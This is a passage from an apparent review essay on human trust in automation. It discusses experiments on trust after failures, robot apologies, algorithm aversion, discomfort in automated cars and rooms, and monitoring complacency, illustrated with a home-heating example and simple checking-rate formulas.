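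Requests to take over had a less consistent effect. Trust dipped after the first request and recovered, but after the second, near the end of the drive, it fell in both groups and was lower still at the final rating. The car was working as designed, since it is supposed to hand over control at its limits. A household might react similarly when a peak-hour event leaves the living room cold, even though the electricity company planned it that way.

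In a second experiment with 47 drivers, Kraus and colleagues warned some of them by explaining beforehand why malfunctions happen and having them experience one during practice. When the car malfunctioned later, trust barely changed among the warned drivers, from 5.75 to 5.67, but fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among drivers who had not been warned. The two groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested the drop in each group separately rather than the difference between them, so the benefit of a warning is plausible but not well established.

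Trust doesn't always recover so completely. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) had people rate an automated car at one intersection after another. Trust grew, dropped sharply when they saw that the car made mistakes, and then grew again, but typically by less than at first. The first mistake lowered trust much more than later ones did.

The beta formula produces all of this without any extra penalty for the first mistake. Starting from even odds, five successes raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.86, and a failure then lowers it to 0.75. Five more successes bring it back only to 0.85, and a second failure lowers it to 0.79, a drop about half as large as the first because the estimate now rests on more experience. Under the formula, however, it takes six successes to make up fully for the first failure, while the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' experiment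 needed one. Their car stopped safely, and they had already seen a similar malfunction in practice, so perhaps they hardly counted it as a failure.

### Why failures count for more

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much successes and failures change trust. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they had to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw which one an algorithm recommended, made a final choice, found out whether that choice was right, and rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

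Failures lowered trust by more than successes raised it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same result and treat it as a bias against failure. They also describe trust as settling down over repeated use of the same automation. As with the beta formula, the asymmetry need not be a bias, because if trust settles and failures are rarer than successes, the average failure has to lower trust by more than the average success raises it. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time, trust rises 80 times and falls 20 times over 100 trials, so for trust to end where it started, the average fall has to be four times the average rise. At 90%, it has to be nine times.

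They also found that a failure reduced trust in the algorithm more when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right. This is harder to explain if people were only counting the algorithm's mistakes, because their trust would then have fallen equally in both cases. Successes raised trust more among people whose own first choice had been wrong.

If this carries over to heating, an occupant who uses a fan heater when the boiler fails to warm the house one evening should lose less trust in the boiler than one who stays cold. Overriding might then protect trust a little, even though it prevents the occupant from seeing whether the heating would have recovered.

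Averages can also hide people who don't react at all. Biswas and colleagues found that most reported beliefs about an AI system did not change after feedback. They also compared 18 models of how each person's reports changed over ten trials on a task, and a model with no change best described 233 of the 656 sequences they could classify. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 trials had not simply seen the AI behave as they expected. The feedback they received was, on average, as far from their beliefs as everyone else's, and by the end their reports were further from the AI's real accuracy than other people's.

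Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted which sequences of reports stayed flat. Many people gave flat reports on one task but not on the others, so users can't be divided into learners and non-learners. The labels are also unreliable, since the method Biswas and colleagues used identified only 60% of simulated people who never updated. Even so, a smooth average curve of falling and recovering trust could come from a group in which many people's trust barely changed and a few people's changed a lot.

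### Apologies and second chances

Another way to try to restore trust is to have the machine talk about its failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a small wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. The robot fetched missing blocks in one task and counted the bricks left in the store in another. It showed a happy face after a success, and after a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

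In the fetching task, average trust rose from 65.3 out of 100 to 76.5 after the success, then fell to 57.0 after the failure. After the apology it rose to 65.6, recovering about 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38%. Every failure was followed by an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, either with time or because people were answering the same questions again.

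In the fetching task, the apology brought ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was back to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence only to the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of the students would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63% would, although it had apologised both times.

This question about a second chance probably comes closer to measuring tolerance than anything else in these experiments. The students' reasons also fit the waiting rule. Some preferred to use the robot for fetching because it could correct a wrong delivery on the next trip, so a mistake would do little harm. Those who gave up on it tended to say that two errors in two simple tasks were too many.

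Other research on robots also finds that verbal repairs have a limited effect on trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its earlier level. The robots in that work kept making mistakes, though, so trust may not have had time to recover between them. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as mistakes accumulate, and that a broken promise can lower trust more sharply than if the robot had used a simpler repair.

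An explanation may work better if it gives people a reason to expect improvement. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) scripted two explanations for a robot that had gone to the wrong room. In the short one, the robot said it had mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a member of staff had since cleaned the lens, which gives people grounds to think the next delivery will go better. Similarly, a thermostat would reassure an occupant by reporting that a fault had been cleared, but not by only apologising for the cold.

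### From trust after an error to waiting during one

These experiments nearly always collect trust ratings after the bad result is over, so they rarely measure how trust affected people's behaviour while things were still going badly. In most of the tasks, waiting also wouldn't improve the result. The picture algorithm is right or wrong at once, and the faulty pump doesn't correct itself. A closer test of tolerance would use a plant whose controller sometimes recovers by itself after several minutes, and record when operators step in. The experimenter would still have to find out when each operator noticed the problem.

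The stakes were also low. Jieun Lee notes that her operators knew the plant was a simulation and that their performance would bring no bonus or penalty. In the terms of the waiting rule, they lost almost nothing with each minute of a bad result, and taking over needed only a few keystrokes. With so little at stake either way, boredom, curiosity or a liking for manual control could easily determine what they did. That may be why six of the nine operators in the replication never changed mode.

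The sessions were also short, at about three hours each in Jieun Lee's experiment and at most two in the robot experiment. No participant had months of reliable operation, which might make an occupant stop thinking about her heating. The pump failures also didn't make anyone cold or ill, so these experiments can't show whether trust makes discomfort easier to bear, as Schoeller and colleagues' theory would suggest.

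## Experiments on discomfort under automatic control

To test whether trust helps people tolerate temporary discomfort, researchers have to make them uncomfortable while a machine is in control and record how they feel at the time. The closest test so far is probably a pair of driving-simulator sessions that Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*.

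### A lever for discomfort

Twenty-eight people aged 20 to 72 sat in a mock-up car that drove itself. The researchers had told them that the pedals and steering wheel did not work and that they only had to watch. Each person pressed a lever on a handheld controller further the more uncomfortable they felt, which gave a continuous reading from 0 to 100. All returned for a second session a year later.

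In one drive, the car approached a truck from behind three times, travelling at 100 km/h while the truck travelled at 80 km/h. In the first year, the car began braking 12.5 m from the truck. In the second year, the researchers delayed the braking until 6 m, when the car was about a second from a collision. Each approach was a temporary bad result that the car always corrected. The other drive, through a city with roadworks, red lights and a vehicle cutting in, was the same in both years.

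Before the first drive, people rated their agreement with "I would trust the driving abilities of an automated vehicle" from 0 to 100. Those who gave higher ratings reported less discomfort in all four drives. The second row below is calculated from the published correlations.

| Correlation of initial trust with discomfort | Truck, year 1 | Truck, year 2 | City, year 1 | City, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
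| As published | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| Holding age constant | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.47 | −0.25 |

This is weak evidence that trust makes people tolerant. The trust score comes from a single question. The researchers correlated discomfort with seven personal characteristics in each of the four drives, for a total of 28 correlations. Only three had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. The smallest p-value, 0.004, was for the correlation between trust and discomfort in the first city drive, but a strict correction for 28 tests would require a value below about 0.002. The sample was also so small that a measured correlation of −0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.75.

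Older people trusted automated cars more and reported less discomfort, so age could explain part of the link between trust and lower discomfort. Holding age constant weakens that link in every drive. Willingness to use an automated car correlated more strongly with trust (0.70) than age did, but only weakly with discomfort (−0.02 to −0.25). This mildly supports the idea that trust itself matters, because if a general liking for the technology explained the link, willingness should also have gone with lower discomfort. Even so, people who are nervous passengers in any car may both distrust automated ones and report a lot of discomfort.

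Participants could not take over, so the lever recorded their discomfort, but not whether they would have tolerated it. Beggiato and colleagues measured something like $c$ in the waiting rule, which is how bad each minute feels, and their result fits the idea that trust lowers $c$. The lever could also help separate noticing from waiting, since a person who starts to press it must have noticed something. But the correlations use each person's average over a whole drive, which combines how hard and how long they pressed, so a trusting person with a low average may have minded the truck less or noticed it later.

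People's discomfort was fairly stable between the two years, with a correlation of 0.82 for the truck drives and 0.71 for the city drives. Correlations between different kinds of drive were at least 0.62. Some of this stability may come from how people use a lever. Seven people never pressed it in the first city drive, and four of them never pressed it in the second one either.

The average discomfort in the city also barely changed. Everyone had already watched the car get safely past the same roadworks and lights, but that one uncomfortable ride did not make them more comfortable a year later. This isn't very surprising, because one ride does little to build trust and a year is long enough to forget the ride. The researchers think that repeated rides, for example in one's own car, might do more. They also expect some discomfort to remain where people can't tell whether the car has noticed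 something, as at red lights, which were among the worst moments in the city. They suggest that the car show that it has seen the light and will slow down in a few seconds, much as some thermostats show when the room will be warm.

### An office that runs itself

*Our Inherent Desire for Control* (Brambilla, Alavi and colleagues, 2017) compared two identical offices in Switzerland. In one, people could open the window and adjust the blinds. The other was fully automated, with no override. Nineteen people spent an hour in each, in varying order, and rated their comfort before and after a 30-minute reading task.

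After the task, participants rated the manual office 0.64 overall and the automated office 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. For thermal comfort, the ratings were 0.64 and 0.56. None of these differences was statistically significant, and before the task the automated office had scored slightly higher overall. Its automatic blinds and ventilation never activated during the sessions, so people weren't reacting to anything the automation did. If the difference is real, it probably came from people knowing that they couldn't change anything, which is an effect of perceived control rather than trust.

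Brambilla and colleagues also conclude that full automation made people more conscious of their surroundings. They did not measure attention directly, but combined the comfort ratings into a few summary scores and found that the main one varied more from person to person in the automated office. Heightened awareness might cause that, but so would differences in taste, if some people liked letting a machine control the room and others found it annoying.

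People who lose control of a room's temperature may notice sooner when it leaves its normal range. The evidence for this comes from people's first hour in an unfamiliar office, though, and an occupant who has had an automatic thermostat for three winters may have stopped thinking about it.

### Expectations and getting used to the heat

People who expect to be comfortable may feel better in a cold room regardless of what they think of the boiler. In *Exploring Information and Comfort Expectations*, Rissetto and Schweiker (2024) had 76 people spend half a day in a room at about 30 °C, each with a small, remote-controlled ceiling fan over the desk. A week earlier, the participants had answered questions about how comfortable they expected to be indoors and what they expected of fans.

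The researchers used the answers to sort people into three groups. The 30 people with positive expectations of both the temperature and the fan were more comfortable in the heat than the 27 with positive expectations of the fan only. The room was equally hot for everyone, so expectation predicted comfort. It may not have caused it, because people who expect to cope with heat may always have coped with it.

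The researchers did vary what people learned about fans. Half the participants watched a short video about climate change and energy targets, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how ceiling fans work and their benefits. The longer video did not make people more comfortable in general. Going by the published coefficients, comfort on a five-point scale was about 0.2 points higher with the longer video among people with positive expectations of both, and about 0.9 points lower among those who had expected the temperature to be unpleasant.

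Rissetto and Schweiker interpret this to mean that information can appeal to people's sense of duty to save energy and so make warm conditions easier to accept. The coefficients fit that interpretation only for people who were already hopeful. If households react in the same way, a company that explains its peak-hour events might mainly persuade those that were already hopeful.

People can also be patient out of duty rather than trust. The researchers cite work in which people who wanted to save energy were more tolerant of energy-saving lamps that performed badly. A household could likewise put up with a cold evening because it believes in saving energy, even if it thinks the thermostat is useless.

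People in that experiment controlled the fan themselves. In *Is there short-term adaptation to repeated thermal stress relief and pleasure?*, Schweiker, Schakib-Ekbatan and colleagues (2026) used a fan that came on automatically. Sixty people sat in a room at about 30 °C through eight 15-minute cycles, each with ten minutes of still air followed by five minutes of air from an almost silent ceiling fan. The fan started within seconds of the planned time in every cycle, so the controller had a perfect record. When the fan came on, people typically went from feeling warm to slightly warm, and from finding the conditions slightly unpleasant to neutral.

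People found the conditions slightly more pleasant as the cycles went on, but their ratings gave no sign that later cycles felt less warm, as they should have if people were getting used to the heat. Growing confidence that the fan would come on could explain the change, since under the beta formula four recoveries raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.83. The researchers point out that people may instead have learned to enjoy the changes, or may have known that the experiment was nearly over. The researchers did not ask about trust, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

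In half of the cycles, the researchers tried to give people a sense of control by showing a button that appeared to start the fan. If nobody pressed it within ten seconds, the fan came on anyway. The button had no clear effect on comfort, but it probably failed to give people a sense of control. The fan took a few seconds to start after a press, and the typical participant felt only slightly controlled from outside, with or without the button. There is no record of who pressed it.

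The temperatures people had recently experienced had a much larger effect in Jung and Jazizadeh's *Understanding the Influence of Short-Term Thermal History on Personalized Thermal Comfort Votes*. Ten people sat in a chamber that slowly warmed from about 20 °C to about 28 °C and then cooled again, and they reported every change in whether they wanted it warmer or cooler. They were comfortable at an average of 21.8 °C while the chamber warmed and 24.9 °C while it cooled, and the comfortable temperature was higher during cooling for all ten.

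No group went through the cooling first, so part of the shift could be a delay in noticing or reporting a change. Still, the 3 °C shift is larger than any change Rush Hour Rewards makes to a home, and it had nothing to do with trust. If the same happens in the cold, an occupant who comes in from a 9 °C street may be content in a room at 19 °C that is warming up, but unhappy at 19 °C if the room has just cooled from 21 °C. An experimenter measuring the effect of trust would have to keep everyone in the same conditions for the hour before the test.

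### Watching an algorithm improve

A learning thermostat may do badly in its first weeks, and its owner might be more patient if she could see it getting better. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested a version of this idea with forecasts. They had 452 people estimate how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day, with eight practice rounds and then a ninth that counted towards a bonus. In the ninth, people made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then change their own. The weight they gave the advice was

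$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who first says 5,000, sees advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,600 gives it a weight of 0.6, or 60%.

The researchers described the adviser as either prediction software or an industry expert. Some people saw no advice until the ninth round. Others saw the adviser's errors throughout the practice rounds. For some of them the errors stayed near 5.5%, and for the rest they shrank from 12% to 4.5%.

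| What people saw in practice | Weight given to software | Weight given to expert |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 75% | 58% |
| Errors that stayed about the same | 40% | 64% |
| Errors that shrank | 64% | 55% |

People relied much less on software they had seen make errors, unless the errors were shrinking. The improving software had a higher average error than the steady software over the practice rounds (6.3% against 5.5%), and its error was no lower in the last round, yet people gave it considerably more weight.

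People may have done this just by forecasting the software's next error, without being forgiving. If errors have fallen steadily to 4.5%, people could reasonably expect an error of about 4.5% or less next time. If errors have varied between 4.5% and 6.3% with no trend, the next one is more likely to be about 5.5%. The practice errors also had no consequences for them, so the experiment measured how much people relied on the software after mistakes, not how patient they were during them.

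Later studies support the idea that beliefs about learning matter. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to avoid algorithms' advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn made people less averse to it. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacón, Kausel and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,167 people on financial and healthcare tasks, and found that people used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without it.

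A manufacturer could easily label a controller as improving even if it hardly does. Owners would then tolerate bad results without good reason, and their trust would be poorly calibrated.

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which an AI system's error made people more suspicious of other AI systems than a comparable human error made them of other people. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from errors. The operators of Muir and Moray's milk plant, by contrast, did not extend their distrust of one component to an independent one, perhaps because they could watch each component at work.

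People can come to rely more on an algorithm even if it never improves. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, people predicted in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They used it more over time, and also learned from the feedback to judge their own forecasting more accurately. In the waiting rule, this resembles learning that overriding is worse than one had thought. An occupant might become more patient with her thermostat after failing a few times to do better by hand.

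Promises have had only a limited effect on trust in robots, and visible improvement may also do more to build trust. People would probably trust a thermostat that shows its errors shrinking more than one that displays a promise to improve.

### When the home overrules the user

A controller can also make someone uncomfortable by overriding what they want. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues studied this in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), using a 3D smart home simulation that people ran on their own computers or phones. In one scenario, a user comes home and tries to turn on the lights, but the home turns them off to save energy, even when the user tries again.

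The researchers varied how strongly the home contradicted the user, how often it stepped in, and how much it did without asking. They received 324 responses and analyzed 128 after discarding those that looked careless or fake. Average trust was 6.3 with at most one weak conflict and 5.7 with several conflicts. How often the home stepped in made no clear difference.

Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts damage trust more when the home acts on its own, but average trust did not fall steadily as the home did more. It was 6.7 when the home only carried out commands, 5.1 when it only gave information and suggestions, 6.4 when it proposed actions and waited for approval, and 5.8 when it acted without asking.

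The participants had known the home for only a few minutes and were presumably sitting in real rooms with working lights. They also had no recovery to wait for, because the home never yielded to them, so the experiment is closer to a peak-hour programme than to a slow warm-up. Device records could show whether people in real homes override more after a conflict.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers raised trust in a randomly chosen group and then exposed everyone to the same temporary discomfort. Berger and colleagues randomly varied what people had seen of the software, but didn't then expose them to anything unpleasant. Beggiato and colleagues gave everyone the same alarming rides, but relied on whatever trust people already had. Schweiker and colleagues had both a real discomfort and a reliable controller. Their experiment would have come much closer if it had included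 a second group whose fan sometimes failed to start, and if the button had really worked.

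## Experiments on how trust changes attention

In such an experiment, researchers would also have to record when each person noticed the discomfort, because people who trust a controller may check it less and notice it later.

An occupant can check the controller's display, such as a thermostat screen that shows the setpoint and whether the heating is on. She can also check the condition being controlled, here the room temperature, by reading a thermometer, and she can notice whether she feels cold. These can conflict. If a lamp is warming the thermostat's sensor, the screen may show 21 °C in a room at 18 °C, and if she is ill, she may feel cold in a room at 21 °C.

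People can monitor some controllers in more ways than others. The driver of an automated car can look at the dashboard, watch the road, or feel the car brake too late. A person using an automated insulin pump can't see her glucose, so she depends on a sensor reading and may feel nothing until the level is far from normal.

### Where drivers look

Much of the evidence on displays and conditions comes from driving simulators, where researchers track people's eyes while the car drives itself. In *Keep your scanners peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016), 35 people did a visually demanding task during the drive. People who reported more trust monitored the automation less often, much as Muir and Moray's operators did with their pump. Participants also monitored it less often as their trust grew over the session.

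The change during the session is more useful evidence than the difference between people. Some drivers may be both trusting and easily absorbed in a task by nature, but these traits would hardly change within one session. Practice could still explain the result if it made drivers both more confident in the car and more absorbed in the task.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) separately measured two ways of monitoring an automated car: reading its display and watching the road. Thirty-four people sat in a real Peugeot 308 in front of a wraparound screen, wearing glasses that recorded their gaze 50 times a second. The car drove itself for parts of the route and handed control back for others. A tablet showed the speed limit, any roadworks or traffic jams ahead, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Afterwards,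 people rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The tablet was the controller's display, while the windscreen, central mirror and speedometer gave information about the condition being controlled. People spent about the same share of their time looking through the windscreen whether they or the car was driving. When the car was driving, they looked at the speedometer a third as much and at the tablet about 1.6 times as much as when they drove.

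Cai and colleagues conclude that people with more trust monitored the car less and paid more attention to the tablet, which they treat as a secondary task. But the tablet showed only information about the drive, so looking at it was a way of monitoring the car. Trust also had no clear effect on how much people looked through the windscreen or at the speedometer. The only sign of less monitoring was that people with more trust took longer to first look at the mirror while the car was driving. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that delay.

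Cai and colleagues' evidence that trust affects gaze is weak. They estimated 78 coefficients for this effect, and eight had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about four. One of the eight was for the mirror and the other seven were for the tablet. While the car was driving, the linear part of the relationship between trust and tablet gaze was close to zero and the squared part was positive, so people with very low or very high trust looked at the tablet for longer than people in the middle. Nervous passengers and interested ones might both read the screen a lot. With 34 people, a few at either end could also produce the curve by themselves.

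Having something else to do probably affects attention as much as trust does. Cai and colleagues gave people no other task, and their participants kept looking ahead. Their paper lists an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues among those that did include other tasks. Its drivers looked at the road 75.4% of the time when driving by hand and 41.2% when the car drove. Like Cai's participants, an occupant with nothing else to do may watch the thermostat closely, however much she trusts it.

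### Checking the aid's diagnosis

Glances are hard to interpret because people can look at a road without checking anything in particular. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulation in which people had to click on a reading to see it. Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, where automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Occasionally a valve or sensor failed and a measurement could drift out of range. An alarm then came on, and an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Participants could accept the diagnosis and start the repair, or first check it by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level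 every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

In this simulation, the aid's message is the controller's display and the readings show the condition. Because the alarm announces every excursion, the experiments measure how carefully people check the diagnosis of a problem they already know about, not how quickly they detect it.

In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with a diagnostic aid and 14 worked without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. While the aid was right, the students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses, and that share barely changed over the two hours. They opened fewer and fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, which seems more like learning to check efficiently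 than carelessness.

Participants also checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which they could confirm only by operating the controls and seeing what happened. Participants whose aid also carried out the repair were most likely to skip these extra steps.

When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it accepted its diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the fault correctly. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it got almost all the other diagnoses right, compared with about 91% for those without it.

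### Looking without seeing

Many of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey review the Berlin experiments up to 2010 and report that up to half of the people who followed wrong advice had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. In the experiment with 56 students, the share was higher, at 11 of 18.

While the aid was right, students who later caught its error and students who missed it spent equally long on each reading. Once the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, presumably because the numbers didn't fit, while the others kept their usual speed.

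Reichenbach and colleagues tested this more directly in an experiment with 88 other students, which Manzey and colleagues later reported in more detail. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had looked at and what they had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had gaps in their memory of the readings.

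The researchers conclude that people can look at a reading without taking it in. But the students answered the questions after making their decisions, so some may have noticed the low flow and later remembered it as normal because the diagnosis they had accepted implied normal flow. The reading times are evidence against this explanation, but they come from the other experiment. In either case, clicks and glances show where people looked but not what they noticed, which is a reason for caution in interpreting crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road.

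### Trust recovers, but checking doesn't fall

The 88 students also provide the best evidence here on whether checking changes with trust. Half of them saw the aid make a mistake at the start. Within each half, the aid then gave some students 5 correct diagnoses and others 20 before a final, wrong one.

| | No early mistake | Early mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened (20-diagnosis groups) | 92.0% | 97.4% |
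| Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the system make an early mistake made people more careful. Those who hadn't seen one skipped 8% of the necessary readings, compared with 2.6% for those who had, and were more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not seem to make people careless. Fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

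Trust, which the students rated on a 10-point scale, fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Under the beta formula, someone who begins with a belief $p_0$ and sees one failure needs

$$s = \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

successes to get back to where they started, however much evidence that belief rested on. Twenty successes is about right for someone who began by expecting the aid to be right 95% of the time. That is a reasonable expectation for an aid they had been told was good but not perfect, so their slow recovery needn't mean that they held a grudge.

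Students who had seen the early mistake kept opening nearly all the necessary readings to the end, even as their trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues infer that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. If so, researchers who relied on a trust questionnaire at the end would have wrongly predicted that these students were checking less. But the students had only about 20 more diagnoses in which to relax, and the researchers had told them to check. Manzey and colleagues also point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop outside the laboratory. In heated homes, for example, checking seems to decline over months.

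### Is it wrong to check less?

If infrequent checking can be the best policy, as Moray argued, then checking less isn't by itself a sign of complacency. Moray and Inagaki concluded in 2000 that researchers have to work out the optimal checking rate before they can call anyone complacent.

In the living room example, again with invented numbers, the heating goes wrong at random times and stays wrong until the occupant sees the fault on the thermostat. If she checks it every 10 minutes, she finds a fault after 5 minutes on average, because it is equally likely to start at any point between two checks. If she checks every 40 minutes, the average is 20 minutes.

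To choose between these, she has to weigh the cost of checking against the cost of finding out late. Let $k$ be the cost of one check, $c$ the cost of each minute of an excursion she hasn't noticed, $M$ the average time between faults and $T$ the time between checks. If faults are rare compared with checks, the cost per minute is roughly

$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{cT}{2M},$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2kM}{c}}.$$

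If a check is as much bother as half a minute of discomfort, then $k = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, and the best interval is the square root of $M$. She should check every 10 minutes if the heating goes wrong every 100 minutes, and every 40 minutes if it goes wrong every 1,600. The table gives the bother of checking and the discomfort over a 16-hour waking day, both in minutes of ordinary discomfort.

| Average time between faults | Time between checks | Average detection delay | Unnoticed discomfort | Bother of checking | Total |
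|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| 100 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 192 | 12 | 204 |
| 1,600 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| 1,600 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Suppose she replaces the unreliable heating with the reliable kind, comes to trust it, and checks it every 40 minutes instead of every 10. She now takes four times as long to notice a fault, but she has only 12 minutes of unnoticed discomfort a day instead of 48, and spends far less effort on checking. She would be complacent if she checked the unreliable heating every 40 minutes, because the combined burden of discomfort and checking would be more than twice as high as if she checked it every 10.

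The harm a problem does matters as much as the controller's reliability. If each minute a problem went unnoticed did 16 times as much harm, as it might with glucose, the best interval for the reliable controller would again be 10 minutes.

This rule is hard to apply to real people for two reasons. First, they don't check at regular intervals. Someone who alternates gaps of 10 and 70 minutes checks every 40 minutes on average, but her average detection delay is 31 minutes instead of 20, because a fault is much more likely to start during a long gap. Researchers therefore can't work out the delay from the number of checks alone. Second, many excursions correct themselves. Someone who checks every 40 minutes will miss half of those that last 20 minutes, and will probably think her heating is steadier than it is.

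Researchers also disagree about the optimal rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models people doing several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated. In this model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the formula above, people should check reliable automation less. The same person could therefore count as complacent under one model but not the other. When applied to earlier data, the sampling model rated people with constantly reliable automation as less efficient monitors than others. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

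Manzey and colleagues dealt with this by analysing each fault and listing the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis, a method Bahner, Hueper and Manzey first used in 2008. By that standard, students were complacent if they skipped necessary readings, but not if they stopped opening ones that were merely useful. The standard assumes that every diagnosis was worth checking in full. However, the aid was wrong once in 19 times in the first experiment, and a wrong repair mostly meant a longer spell of manual control, so a student who found the checks tedious could make a reasonable case for skipping a few.

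### Competition for attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains complacency by how people divide their attention. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A person in this position may check the automation less without ever deciding that it needs less checking, because she attends to the manual tasks first and gives the automated one whatever attention is left.

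This fits the driving experiments, in which people kept looking ahead when they had nothing else to do. But the explanation is closer to Moray and Inagaki's than the dispute suggests. A competing task raises $k$ in the formula, because the person has to interrupt that task to check. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 doubles the best interval between checks, so a busy person should check less. An experimenter who added a second task and saw less checking could not tell which explanation was right.

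Cases where students open readings without taking them in are better for distinguishing a choice to pay less attention from unintended drift. These students go to all the trouble of checking and get none of the benefit, which could make sense only for someone who wanted to appear to follow instructions. This supports the idea that people's attention can drift away from automated tasks without their deciding to let it, and that those who still appear to be checking may not realise this has happened. But the evidence is limited to four students' memories and the reading times of a few dozen others.

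A person may check a controller less because she has learned that it is reliable and trusts it, in which case she should check more if she loses that trust. She may also check less because she is busy, and then she might do the same with a controller she distrusts. In the Berlin experiment, the early mistake made students check more although their other tasks stayed the same, so people's beliefs about a controller seem to affect how much they check it. But the students may have been reacting to the mistake as a sign that the researchers had meant their warning.

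### When the body does the checking

None of these experiments measured attention to bodily sensation. The spacecraft cabins were simulated on a screen, so participants couldn't feel the air get stuffy, and the eye trackers in the driving experiments couldn't record what drivers felt. This is a gap for heating, because occupants can feel cold without checking a display.

Suppose the boiler fails when it is 9 °C outside and 21 °C in the living room. With the same 90-minute time constant as before, the room cools to 19 °C in about 16 minutes. If the occupant always notices the cold at 19 °C, she will find out within that time even if she never checks the thermostat. If she also checks a display that reports boiler faults, the average delay is 5 minutes when she checks every 10 minutes and 13 minutes when she checks every 40. If she relied on the display alone, the average delays would be 5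 and 20 minutes.

Trust should therefore delay detection less with heating than with glucose or airspeed, which people monitor mainly through instruments and alarms. The difference is greatest for people who rarely check. Someone who checks her glucose every four hours would take two hours on average to notice that it had started to rise, unless an alarm sounded first. Someone who checks her thermostat as often would still feel the cold within 16 minutes.

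Feeling cold may still depend on attention. People absorbed in their work can miss a gradual change, and people who have lost control of a room may become more alert to it. There was weak evidence of this second effect in the Swiss office comparison. On a busy evening, the occupant might not notice the cold until 18 °C instead of 19 °C, which would take about ten minutes longer.

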